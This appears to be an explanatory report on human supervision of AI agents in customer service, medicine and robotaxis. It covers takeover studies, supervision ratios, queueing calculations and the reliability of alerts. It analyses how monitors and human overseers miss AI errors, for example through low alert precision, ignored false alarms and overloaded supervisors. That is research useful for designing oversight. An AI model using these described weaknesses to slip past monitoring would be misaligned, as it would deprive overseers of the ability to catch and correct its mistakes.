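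Suppose two customers both start by politely asking why their refund is too small. One accepts the explanation and the other gets angry. If both are talking to the agent, only the angry customer's chat can end up in the emotional group. The researchers matched that chat to a human-handled one based only on how it began, so the customer in the comparison chat may or may not have become angry. As a result, chats that went badly are compared with a mixture. Even if workers had taken over at the ideal moment and tried their hardest, the emotional chats might have looked worse than average.

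The same selection leaves easier chats in the group with no takeover. Easy chats are quick for anyone to handle, so some of the 48% time saving probably comes from the customers' simpler problems rather than the agent's speed. But easy chats should also get good ratings, which makes the fall of 0.86 points more worrying.

Workers who took over on their own initiative may also have chosen chats they thought they could save. Their results were better than those after emotional alerts. The gap in repeat contacts is about nine percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly five or six. But the gap in ratings is 0.4 points, with a margin of about 0.5, so it could be due to chance.

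Earlier takeover may still be better, and the pattern in the data fits that idea. A direct test would take chats with the same early signs of frustration and hand half to a worker immediately and half a few messages later. Until someone runs this test, we won't know how large any benefit is.

If timing is the cause, companies could use either a monitor that detects frustration sooner or workers who only supervise, as Wang and colleagues suggest. Full-time supervisors might step in earlier, but they would spend their days with annoyed customers and gradually lose touch with ordinary service work.

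Alibaba's mixed role also had an advantage. Customers rated the chats workers handled alone 0.09 points higher when the agent took some of the workers' load. Workers switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less on other things during each one. They had more attention for their own customers, though they might otherwise have spent some of that attention watching the agent.

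These results come from a system that Alibaba developed in May 2024. A current agent would probably run into its limits less often, so the 65% figure is a poor guide to how many takeovers a company should expect today. The conversations were also written, and after a takeover, workers took around twenty seconds to answer each message. That is normal in a chat but would be very awkward on the phone.

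### When doctors watched and did nothing

Supervisors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had much better conditions. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 patients who chatted in writing with Google's medical AI, AMIE, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. At the end of the chat, AMIE told patients which diagnoses were possible and suggested that they discuss them at the appointment, whereas the version that Vedadi and colleagues tested with actors had to leave all individual advice to a doctor.

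A physician watched each chat from beginning to end over a video call, with the patient's screen shared and her own camera off. Seven physicians took turns. Each had only one conversation to follow, at the speed at which a patient types, and the training to recognise a bad answer. She was supposed to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- She was immediately concerned that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
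- The patient became significantly distressed because of the AI.
- She saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
- The patient asked to end the session.

After the chat, she stayed on the call to answer the patient's questions and correct any errors.

No physician stopped a chat, but on three occasions the supervising physician spoke to the patient during the chat or at the end of it. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had said that the date of a past operation was in the future.

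A hundred chats without a stop is reassuring but doesn't rule out an occasional problem. If 3% of such chats needed stopping, and supervisors always noticed, the chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats would be about 5% (0.97^100). By the usual statistical standard, the result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. If all those patients had used AMIE, a 3% rate would have meant stopping about 44 chats.

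The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first fifty of the hundred chats, then switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because patients were waiting too long for replies. For either model alone, zero in fifty is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

These figures measure how often supervisors stopped a chat, not how often AMIE made a serious mistake. If AMIE made a serious mistake in 5% of chats and supervisors noticed half of those mistakes, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats. To find out whether supervisors notice serious mistakes, the researchers would have needed to plant some, or have a second group of doctors search the transcripts for mistakes the supervisors had missed.

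Panels of three physicians rated each conversation afterwards, and no physician rated a chat they had supervised. The panels found few serious faults in the history-taking. AMIE inadequately covered past illnesses in two cases, family history in four and medication in one. This makes it less likely that the supervisors missed a series of obvious blunders, although the raters were assessing the quality of the conversations, not checking the supervisors' work.

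In ten of the 98 cases that the researchers followed up, AMIE's list of diagnoses didn't include the one the patient finally received. A supervisor wouldn't necessarily have been right to stop those ten chats, because the researchers established the final diagnosis from eight weeks of records, sometimes after tests and specialist visits, and the patients were about to see a doctor anyway. But wrong medical advice can be hard to recognise when it's given, whereas a supervisor can check a return limit against a written policy.

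The supervisors may also have let some errors go because they knew they could correct them in a debrief a few minutes later. A physician who saw AMIE get a date wrong, for example, had little reason to interrupt. Five of the seven supervisors were interviewed later, and they described themselves mostly as observers once the chat was under way. They were often busiest before it began, when they helped patients log in and share their screens.

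The study left out many of the patients for whom supervision might have mattered most. It excluded people with known pregnancies or mental health complaints, and anyone the clinic's staff had judged to need emergency care. Of the 114 people who started a chat, two are not among the hundred because the chat revealed a pregnancy-related or mental health concern. The patients also all knew that a doctor was watching, which may have discouraged them from testing or misleading the AI.

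The doctor who saw the patient next didn't always provide a second check. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed after the appointments, the patients' own clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary beforehand.

Brodeur and colleagues accept that this kind of supervision takes a lot of resources, but suggest it can serve as a gold standard. Such supervision makes sense for a first trial with real patients, but hardly for ordinary use.

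### Checking messages after they have arrived

The French health insurer Alan had doctors rate each message from its chat agent, Mo, within fifteen minutes, which was less demanding than watching continuously. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports on three weeks of this in September and October 2024. The doctor could stop Mo at any time, but the patient usually saw each message first.

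If a message was bad enough, the doctor could hide it. The patient then saw only that a message had been hidden, and the doctor had to take over the conversation. Mo never resumed after a doctor had stopped it. At the end of every conversation with Mo, the doctor had to write to the patient, confirm or correct the advice, and answer any remaining questions.

The trial began with 1,566 conversations. Mo classed 640 of them as out of scope because they concerned insurance or paperwork, or because the patient showed signs of mental distress. Alan randomly offered Mo to 474 of the other 926 patients, and the remaining 452 talked only to a doctor. Of the patients offered Mo, 340 accepted and 298 completed a conversation.

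Patients who used Mo were slightly more satisfied, with an average rating of 4.58 out of 5, compared with 4.42 in the other group. They also found the information a little clearer, and reported about the same levels of trust and empathy. But only a fifth of patients left a rating, and those in the Mo group were less likely to. The ratings also reflect both Mo's replies and the doctor's message at the end.

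The doctors rarely intervened. They rated 95% of Mo's 1,265 messages positively, rated 45 as poor, and hid three. Lizée and colleagues report that the hidden messages caused no harm. They take the three as confirmation that the doctors were needed, which may well be right for those three patients.

Replies in the Mo group typically came within twelve seconds, and patients typically answered in just over a minute. Mo sent only about four messages per conversation, so many exchanges could have finished in five or six minutes. A doctor who used the full fifteen minutes might hide a message after the patient had read it, replied and put the phone away. The final check-in was therefore important because it let the doctor reach the patient with a correction.

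As in Boston, nobody tested what the supervisors missed. The doctor who supervised a conversation also graded it, so she could easily miss the same error both times. Most of the researchers worked for Alan, which wrote in its own summary of the trial that no conversation raised safety concerns, "thanks to their supervision". The paper more cautiously reports that no doctor judged a whole conversation dangerous, but that one flagged potentially dangerous inaccuracies. Without an unsupervised group, there is no way to tell how much of Mo's record was due to the doctors.

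Alan has since given Mo a larger role. Alan's *Researching AI products*, published in November 2025, reports that Mo now accounts for 30% of the company's teleconsultation traffic and that members show it pictures of their skin and laboratory results. The 2024 trial excluded conversations with attachments. The update includes no new figures on how often doctors hide messages or take over, though such figures would be more useful now than in 2024.

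### The people behind the drive-through

People can also do so much of the work that "supervision" is the wrong word. Presto Automation sold a voice system that took drive-through orders at restaurants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated the company's statements to investors and described how the system worked in an order that Presto accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

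According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto introduced its own technology in September 2022. The software turned the customer's speech into text and showed it to workers in places such as the Philippines and India, who entered the order. The system then read a confirmation back to the customer. It could not process any order without these workers. From June 2023, Presto tested a more advanced version at a few restaurants, where people still had to enter about 70% of orders.

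These workers had control over a customer's order before it took effect, while Alibaba's workers and Alan's doctors usually had no such control over the agent's words. This was feasible because an order for two burgers and a coffee is short, comes from a fixed menu, and takes little judgment to enter. The arrangement was closer to a call centre with automatic transcription than to an AI with a supervisor. The SEC's order gives no figures for the errors workers prevented or the time customers waited.

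Presto meanwhile told investors that its product was "eliminating human order taking" and that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention. It counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff, not those by the workers abroad. In January 2023, one executive objected internally that Presto was advertising its accuracy while the "AI is doing NONE of the work". That December, Presto disclosed that the restaurants using its own technology averaged only 85%, even by its narrow definition of intervention.

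### What the supervisors changed

Presto's case was extreme, but intervention rates elsewhere also depend on what the researchers count. In the AMIE and Mo trials, most of the human contribution fell outside the official count. AMIE's count of zero stops excludes three spoken remarks and a doctor's debrief after every chat. In Mo's trial, the official count was three hidden messages, although a doctor also wrote to every patient at the end.

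| System | Interventions | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| Taobao's agent | Takeovers in 65% of chats | The rest of the conversation, and sometimes the outcome, such as a refund |
| AMIE | No stops and three remarks in 100 chats | One wrong date, plus questions and advice about possible emergencies |
| Mo | Three of 1,265 messages hidden | What the patient could still see, and who continued the conversation |
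| Presto's own technology | Every order at first, about 70% in the later pilot | The order itself, before the kitchen received it |

Intervention rates are a poor guide to how well people supervised. A high rate can mean that supervisors were alert, the AI was weak or, as on Taobao, monitors passed on chats automatically, while a low rate can mean that the AI made few mistakes or that people missed them. Only the Taobao experiment has enough interventions to compare their results. Workers there could finish tasks that the agent couldn't, but they had less success with customers who were already angry.

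The four arrangements would have given a supervisor different chances of catching the agent's mistake on the billing call. Taobao's monitors would probably have stayed silent, because the customer was happy and asking about an ordinary refund. A reviewer with fifteen minutes, like Mo's, might have read "thirty days" only after the customer had hung up, but in time to hold the $120. A worker who had to enter the refund herself, as Presto's staff entered orders, could have checked the dates before any money moved. A supervisor who followed the whole call, like the physicians in Boston, would have had the best chance of correcting the agent while the customer was still on the line, but the company would need a supervisor for every call.

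## How many conversations can one person supervise?

One company says a supervisor can oversee four AI calls at once, and another advertises one supervisor for every fifty. Neither figure seems to come with a published measurement of what supervisors catch. The realistic number depends mainly on how often a conversation needs a person, and for how long. If one conversation in twenty needs five minutes of help, each supervisor on a team can answer the alerts from about twenty conversations. But a supervisor can closely follow only one or two conversations at a time, so one responsible for twenty would miss nearly everything that doesn't raise an alert.

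### Where the quoted ratios come from

A supervision ratio is the number of simultaneous AI conversations per supervisor, written 1:N. Sanas (2026), a speech-technology company, announced Supervised AI in October and promised to put a human in charge of every AI customer conversation. *Sanas Supervised AI for contact centers* (Foroudian, 2026) gives the product's limit as 1:4. The software alerts the supervisor when a call needs her, and she has the same controls as in UltraCart's software. After taking over a call, she can also hand it back to the AI agent, which Alibaba's workers couldn't do. In early November, Sanas offered the product by invitation only and planned a wider release from December.

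Foroudian gives no figures for how many mistakes the supervisors catch, or for how much worse they do with four calls than with one. Four may be a cautious choice, since the product is meant for industries such as banking and healthcare, where errors can do serious harm. It is also expensive, because a company would still need one supervisor for every four calls in progress.

The 1:50 ratio is for supervising human staff, not AI. Observe.AI's *Supervisor Agent* advertises it as a "span of control", next to a promise to flag risks in under five seconds. The software checks every call and shows the supervisor where to look. Observe.AI doesn't explain how it arrived at fifty. Even if the number is right for human staff, they can tell their supervisor when they are stuck, and many will notice when they have said something wrong.

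Ordinary call centres have lower ratios. Brad Cleveland, a consultant writing in Smart Customer Service, says many have eight to twelve employees per supervisor. Technical support centres can have as few as five, and one well-known retailer has several dozen, a ratio he doesn't recommend. He thinks 5:1 or 20:1 could be as justifiable as the usual range, and warns against rules of thumb.

The supervisor on the billing call has twelve conversations, so she is at the top of the usual range. But these ratios describe managers who coach staff and listen to a sample of calls. Nobody expects them to hear every call, so the ratios aren't evidence that one person can watch twelve conversations at once.

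### A formula from robotics

Researchers who study robots have a simple formula for how many machines one person can run. They call this number the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. If each robot can work for twenty minutes and then needs five minutes of help, the operator can keep four working while she helps a fifth, so the fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5.

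The same formula gives an optimistic answer for phone calls. Suppose calls last 8 minutes, 5% of them need a person, and each takeover lasts 5 minutes. The agent then handles an average of twenty calls, or 160 minutes of conversation, per takeover. The fan-out is 160 ÷ 5 + 1, or 33 calls.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that this formula leaves out the time machines spend waiting for the operator. A drone might wait because she is busy with another drone, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. They add both kinds of waiting to the interaction time:

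fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In a test of the effect, twelve participants, most of them officers or officers in training, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones followed a preset plan, but the participants had to change it when targets or threats changed. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven such changes and one with thirteen.

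In the busier session, the waiting times reduced the estimated number of drones a person could control by 36% to 67%, depending on the planning software. A drone waited an average of 264 seconds for the participant to realise that it needed help, compared with 35 seconds in a queue while the participant finished with another drone.

Cummings and Mitchell counted a delay as unnoticed only if the participant wasn't working on anything else, so these participants had time to help but didn't see the problem. Similarly, a call supervisor may be missing a problem even when her screen shows no takeovers in progress.

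More automation didn't solve this. The 36% reduction remained even in the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within thirty seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes, but participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. A dashboard that keeps offering a call supervisor small suggestions could have the same effect.

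Only three participants used each version of the software, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Cummings and Mitchell also present their formula as an upper limit and warn against applying the results to other fields. It is easier to generalize the point that people can fail to notice a problem even when they are free to deal with it.

If a call that needed help waited an average of five minutes, the corrected formula would cut the fan-out from 33 to 17. Even 17 overstates how many calls one person can supervise, because the formula treats a delay only as lost working time. A drone can often circle until somebody attends to it, but an 8-minute phone call may be over after a five-minute wait.

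### What happens when alerts arrive together

Fan-out is based on averages, so it doesn't show how often two conversations need the supervisor at once. Queueing theory estimates how often that happens, and companies already use it to decide how many people should answer their phones.

If a supervisor has 20 conversations running at all times and the other numbers stay the same, 2.5 new conversations start every minute, because each lasts 8 minutes. If 5% need a person, she gets an alert every 8 minutes on average and spends 5 minutes on each, so she is busy 62.5% of the time.

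If alerts arrive at random, the supervisor will be busy with an earlier takeover when 62.5% of them arrive. Under the usual queueing assumptions, the customers who have to wait will wait 13 minutes on average, and most of their calls would end before she got to them. This happens even though her workload is below the 70% mark. Earlier studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite found that operators perform significantly worse above that level.

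Now suppose that ten supervisors share 200 conversations, and whoever is free takes the next alert. The ratio is still 1:20, and each supervisor is still busy 62.5% of the time, but only about 13% of alerts have to wait. The figure comes from Erlang C, a formula that telephone engineers developed to calculate how often a caller finds every line or operator busy. If *c* is the number of supervisors and *a* is the average number busy at once, the share of alerts that wait is:

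W ÷ (S + W), where W = (a^c ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a), and S is the sum of a^k ÷ k! for k from 0 to c − 1

With one supervisor, *a* is 0.625 and the formula also gives 0.625. With ten, *a* is 6.25 and it gives 0.126.

| Supervisors sharing | Conversations | Alerts that wait | Average wait for those that do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 62.5% | 13 minutes 20 seconds |
| 2 | 40 | 48% | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
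| 5 | 100 | 27% | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 10 | 200 | 13% | 1 minute 20 seconds |

Sharing helps because a customer waits only if all ten supervisors are busy at the same moment. But a supervisor may take over a conversation she has never seen. At 1:20 this matters little, since she would hardly have been following it anyway. A buyer therefore learns little from the ratio alone, because one company running at 1:20 can leave almost five times as many alerts waiting as another at the same ratio.

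The results also depend heavily on the takeover rate. If 7% of conversations need help instead of 5%, a supervisor working alone at 1:20 is busy 87.5% of the time, and the average wait for customers who have to queue rises from 13 minutes to 40.

At the 65% takeover rate in Alibaba's experiment, one supervisor could not keep up with even four calls at once, because they would bring her 1.6 minutes of work every minute. With two calls, she would be busy 81% of the time. Alibaba's workers coped because the agent handled only a small share of their chats, and they could write to several customers in turn.

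Shorter takeovers would help as much as rarer ones. Under Sanas's design, a supervisor might correct one answer in a minute and hand the call back to the agent. At that length, even a 65% takeover rate would keep her busy only a third of the time at 1:4. But she would have to understand the situation very quickly. Cummings and Mitchell think people need some time to get back into a problem whenever they switch, but couldn't measure how much.

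### What the calculation leaves out

The queueing model is kind to the supervisor in several ways. It assumes that:

- the monitor catches every conversation that needs a person and raises no false alarms, each of which would cost her time;
- she can start work on an alert the moment she is free;
- customers wait as long as necessary, when in practice some would hang up, which would shorten the queue by leaving them without help.

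Some of the model's assumptions may overstate the waits. It assumes that takeovers vary widely in length, with many short ones and a few very long ones. If every takeover lasted exactly five minutes, 62.5% of alerts would still have to wait for a supervisor working alone, but the average wait would be half as long.

The most dangerous assumption is that alerts arrive independently. All 200 conversations use the same agent, so one fault can affect many of them together. If the refund system broke down and 80 customers needed a person at once, helping them would take 400 minutes of work. Ten supervisors who already spend 62.5% of their time on ordinary takeovers would need an hour and 47 minutes to catch up, even if engineers repaired the system immediately.

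Sharing conversations doesn't help here. A supervisor working alone would have eight of her 20 customers waiting and would take just as long, an hour and 47 minutes. The company would do better to stop sending new calls to the agent, or to prevent it from starting refunds, than to have supervisors help customers one at a time. But it would need somebody with the authority to do that quickly, and all ten supervisors may be on the phone.

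The agent's mistake on the billing call would not cause a backlog like that. If it told 80 happy customers that they had thirty days, the supervisors would still have little to do that afternoon.

### How much a supervisor can watch

So far the supervisor has only answered alerts. To find a problem that the monitor missed, she has to use the time between takeovers. This table uses the same 8-minute calls and 5-minute takeovers.

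| Ratio | Time spent on takeovers if 5% of calls need one | Takeover rate that would keep her busy 70% of the time | Time left to watch each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:4 | 12.5% | 28% | 1 minute 45 seconds |
| 1:12 | 37.5% | 9% | 25 seconds |
| 1:20 | 62.5% | 6% | 9 seconds |
| 1:50 | More than she has | 2% | None |

The supervisor on the billing call can give each of her twelve conversations 25 seconds. If she divides her attention evenly, the chance that she is listening when the agent says "thirty days" is about one in nineteen. At Sanas's ratio of 1:4, the chance would be better than one in five. Even if she hears the words, she still has to recognise the mistake.

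Reading transcripts is faster than listening to calls, but not fast enough for one person to follow many calls at once. An 8-minute call at 150 words a minute produces a 1,200-word transcript, which takes five minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Someone who did nothing else could keep up with 1.6 simultaneous calls. She could skim, and good monitoring software would direct her to the right passages. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes overseeing AI agents as a matter of allocating attention, whereas older systems mainly needed commands. With one supervisor for 20 calls, there is very little attention to allocate, so the quality of oversight depends almost entirely on how well the software allocates it.

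A company therefore needs to decide whether it is hiring someone to respond to alerts or to notice what the alerts miss. Twenty conversations may be a reasonable load for the first job, but even four is a lot for the second.

### Taking over several chats at once

A supervisor can take over only one phone call at a time. In text chat, she can start on a second conversation while the first customer is typing, though this may not double her capacity.

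The evidence from human chat staff is discouraging. In *When More Is Less* (2018), Goes and colleagues studied a large American service company whose staff could chat with several customers at once. They combined chat transcripts and customer surveys with server logs showing how many chats each employee had open. Customers couldn't see that they were sharing an employee's attention. When staff handled more chats, customers waited longer for replies during the conversation and were less likely to have their problems solved. Both made customers less satisfied, though some minded more than others.

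These employees wrote every reply themselves, so the study is most relevant to a supervisor who has already taken over two or three chats, and less relevant to one who is watching the agent handle twenty. Still, it shows a problem with treating each takeover as a fixed five minutes of work, because each conversation lasts longer if she takes on three customers at once. Some customers whose problems she fails to solve will presumably come back, and a few will need a person again.

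### Waymo's remote staff

The best-documented case of a few people backing up a large number of AI systems comes from driving. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies about the staff who remotely assist their vehicles. Waymo wrote in its letter to the senator (2026) that it had about 70 such people on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 robotaxis, or about one person for every 43 vehicles.

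Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published the same day, explains that these people don't continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request and keeps driving. Software assigns the request to an available person with the right certification. That person may answer a simple question, such as whether the car is clean, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car decides whether to use the advice, and the person becomes available for a request from any other car.

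The exchange usually takes seconds, so the interaction time in the fan-out formula is tiny. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the car's software resolves the problem before the person answers, so ignoring a request for a few seconds normally does no harm. All 70 people also belong to one pool, although only some can handle the harder requests. A high ratio of cars to people works best under these conditions.

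Its ratio is also less extreme than it looks. Waymo provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week, which works out at about 34 trips per hour for each person on duty. Each trip could therefore have up to 106 seconds of a person's time. A call supervisor at 1:20 gets through 150 eight-minute conversations an hour, which leaves 24 seconds for each. To offer its customers as much human time as Waymo's staffing allows per trip, the call centre would need a ratio of about 1:4.5. (A minute of driving may need more or less help than a minute of talking, and some of Waymo's staff deal with collisions and the police, so this is only a rough comparison.)

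Waymo hasn't disclosed how much of those 106 seconds its staff use. It withheld its request rates and its official ratio as confidential business information, and argued that the raw number of requests isn't material to judging how well its cars perform. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Markey is a critic of the industry, but his complaint is fair, because without the request rate, outsiders can't tell whether 70 people are plenty or barely enough, or how much the cars depend on them.

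The report also describes a case in which human help made things worse. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended because it relied on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo's cars are supposed to be able to reject bad advice, but this one didn't. Markey's office asks whether the worker had outdated images or no American driving licence, but doesn't establish either. A count of successful requests could still have included this one, because the car asked for help and a person answered.

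A call centre can't simply adopt Waymo's ratio, mainly because Waymo's cars request help. The agent on the billing call lacks the correct return limit, fourteen days, so nothing prompts it to request help. A monitor can raise an alert instead, but only if it has the correct limit.

A vehicle can also do something safe while it waits. If nobody responded, Aurora's driverless trucks would pull off the freeway or make a similar manoeuvre, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). An AI agent can stop talking or promise that somebody will call back, but the customer has already heard what it said. A person who takes over an angry customer's call also has to learn what has gone wrong and then stay for several minutes, whereas Waymo's workers usually finish in seconds.

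Some of this arrangement would carry over to call centres. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer vehicles available if necessary. A call centre could likewise send fewer new calls to the AI agent when its supervisors are close to their limit. Adjusting the number of calls per supervisor to the workload during the day makes more sense than setting it once.

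The agent could also ask a shared pool of staff short questions while it kept talking. If 5% of calls produced one question that took a person twenty seconds to answer, 20 conversations would take about 4% of that person's time. This would work well for a customer whose router was lost in the post, because the agent could recognise that its instructions didn't cover the case. The agent already has an answer for the customer with the late router, so it wouldn't ask about that call.

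## How should a system alert its supervisor?

An alert should reach the supervisor while she can still change the outcome and show her within seconds what is wrong. She also has to believe it, which is difficult because serious mistakes are so rare that even a good monitor will raise far more false alarms than real ones, and people tend to respond slowly or not at all to an unreliable alarm. A company can limit the damage by interrupting her only for the likeliest and most urgent problems, and by holding refunds and other actions until she has had time to review them.

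### Choosing a threshold

The signs that a call is going wrong are usually ambiguous. A monitor can combine them into a score, but the company has to decide how high the score must be before the supervisor gets an alert. An alert about a real problem is a hit, and an alert about a call that was fine is a false alarm. A real problem that triggers no alert is a miss.

Lowering the threshold for an alert catches more real problems but also raises more false alarms. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with breast cancer screening. A radiologist who orders further tests whenever the chance of cancer is above 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers but also alarm 20 of every 100 women without cancer. With a threshold of 2%, she might find 95 of the cancers and alarm 50 of the healthy women. Changing the threshold doesn't make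 her better at reading scans, so she needs better evidence to find more cancers without raising more false alarms.

As Swets and colleagues explain, the best threshold depends on how common the problem is and what each kind of mistake costs. In its simplest form, the rule is to raise an alert when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the probability that the call has gone wrong, B is the benefit of catching the problem, and C is the cost of a false alarm. Suppose that catching the mistake on the billing call saves $120, and that a false alarm takes one minute of a supervisor who costs $30 an hour, or 50 cents. An alert is then worth raising at any probability above about 0.4%. On this reckoning, the company should accept up to 240 false alarms for each hit.

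### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 calls go seriously wrong. A monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Calls that went seriously wrong | Other calls |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 499 |
| No alert | 2 | 9,481 |

The monitor raises 517 alerts, and 18 of them point to a real problem. This share, its alert precision, is 3.5%.

Precision is this low because the problem occurs in only 0.2% of calls (the base rate). If it occurred in 5% of calls, the same monitor would raise 450 real alerts and 475 false ones, and its precision would be 49%. So a company will overestimate its monitor's precision if it tests the monitor on a sample with a larger share of bad calls than occurs in real use.

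Overall accuracy is even less informative. This monitor classifies 9,499 of the 10,000 calls correctly, so a vendor could truthfully call it 95% accurate, but a monitor that never raised an alert would classify 99.8% of them correctly.

To reach a precision of 50%, the monitor could raise only 18 false alarms in 9,980 good calls. That is a rate of 0.18%, about 28 times lower than before. Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns when patients are getting worse. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, a paper in *Critical Care*, compares two hypothetical warning scores for a condition that affects 2% of inpatients. Both catch 99% of cases, but the first wrongly flags 1% of patients without the condition and the second flags 4%. The higher false-alarm rate cuts precision from about two thirds to one third.

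A supervisor who oversees twelve eight-minute calls at a time covers 720 calls in an eight-hour shift. The monitor in the example would send her about 37 alerts, of which 1.3 on average would be real. If each alert takes a minute to check, she has time to check them all. Doing so would also save money, since checking all 517 alerts would cost about $260, while 18 mistakes like the one on the billing call would cost $2,160. But this assumes that she stays equally careful through all 37 alerts.

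### How people respond to unreliable alarms

The evidence on how a system should alert its supervisor comes from laboratory tasks, many modelled on flying, rather than from AI conversations. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left its permitted range, which took some mental arithmetic to work out. The gauge left its range in 40 of 80 half-minute trials.

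One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also went off in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm never went off in a normal trial but missed 32 failures.

| Alarm | Time to respond when a true alarm sounded |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.41 seconds |
| Many misses | 0.37 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 seconds |
| None (same trials, no alarm) | 0.91 seconds |

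The students with many false alarms took four times as long to respond as those with a perfect alarm, and longer than those with no alarm. They still reported 93% of the failures that the alarm caught, which Dixon and colleagues take to suggest that the students were checking the gauge before responding. These students also did worse at the joystick task, even while the alarm was silent. Yet 40 of their 72 alarms were real, a precision of 56%, which would be excellent for a monitor of rare mistakes on calls.

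People may also answer fewer alarms when many are false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest responded to all the alarms or to none.

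Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy if the alarms look alike. When 75% are true, someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), because she ignores some true alarms and answers some false ones.

If the supervisor matched her response rate to a precision of 3.5%, she would answer about 18 of the 517 alerts. If she couldn't tell them apart, she would probably reach fewer than one of the 18 real problems. This calculation assumes a reliability well below the lowest that Bliss and colleagues tested, and a real supervisor can glance at an alert before she dismisses it. Still, it shows how nearly all problems could go unresolved even when a monitor catches 90% of them.

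*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) found that participants only partly adjusted to how valid a warning was, and kept responding to worthless ones throughout the experiment. Worthless warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were integrated with the information participants were judging. A coloured badge on a call's card is integrated in this way, so a company should be more confident in a signal before showing it as a badge than before adding it to a separate list.

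It is less clear whether false alarms do more harm than misses. Dixon and colleagues' students were worse at detecting failures with the alarm that gave false alarms than with the one that missed failures. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) tested 65 students on a flight simulation, with either no alarm or one that caught between 69% and 94% of failures. Every group with an alarm did better at the monitoring task than the group without one, though with the worst alarm this took more attention and somewhat reduced performance on another task. These results favour a strict threshold. But *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found that performance improved with four false alarms for every miss.

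The effort of checking may explain some of the difference. A false alarm that takes one glance to dismiss is a small nuisance, but Dixon and colleagues' students had to do arithmetic each time. A supervisor who must open a transcript and look up the return policy is in a similar position, so she may tolerate more false alarms if the evidence is presented better.

### Is there a minimum reliability?

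A common rule of thumb is that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than none. It comes from Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who in 2007 combined 35 comparisons of people working with and without an imperfect aid. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison by whether the aid had significantly helped, significantly hurt or made no clear difference. The line they fitted to these scores crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a margin of error from 63% to 77%.

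Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, and measured the size of each effect. They put the crossing point at 65%, but with a much wider margin, from 39% to 72%. All the comparisons in which the aid did harm came from two studies by the same research group, one of them the published version of the gauge experiment. Without those two studies, there would have been no crossing point.

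The rule's definition of "reliability" also suits rare problems badly, because it is the share of all cases in which the aid was right, including those in which it correctly stayed silent. The monitor in the example would pass easily at 95%, but without the 9,481 correct silences its reliability falls to 3.5%. Rein and colleagues found the same problem with an air traffic warning system, which did better than 65% when they counted a large number of correct silences and fell short of that level when they counted none.

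Researchers found no reliable relationship between alert precision and how much an aid helped, so they couldn't set a minimum for precision. A company has no good reason to adopt 70% as its target. It would do better to measure how quickly its supervisors answer real alerts, and how many they dismiss, at its system's current precision.

### Early alerts and certain alerts

The company also has to choose how long the monitor should gather evidence before alerting the supervisor. An early alert is more likely to be wrong, but a late one may come when the supervisor can no longer do anything. In its discussion of hospital software that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, *Early Warning Systems* (2019) notes that two systems with the same precision can differ greatly in how soon they raise the alarm. Predicting sepsis before it develops gives staff more time, but the paper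 notes that accurate prediction is harder than detection.

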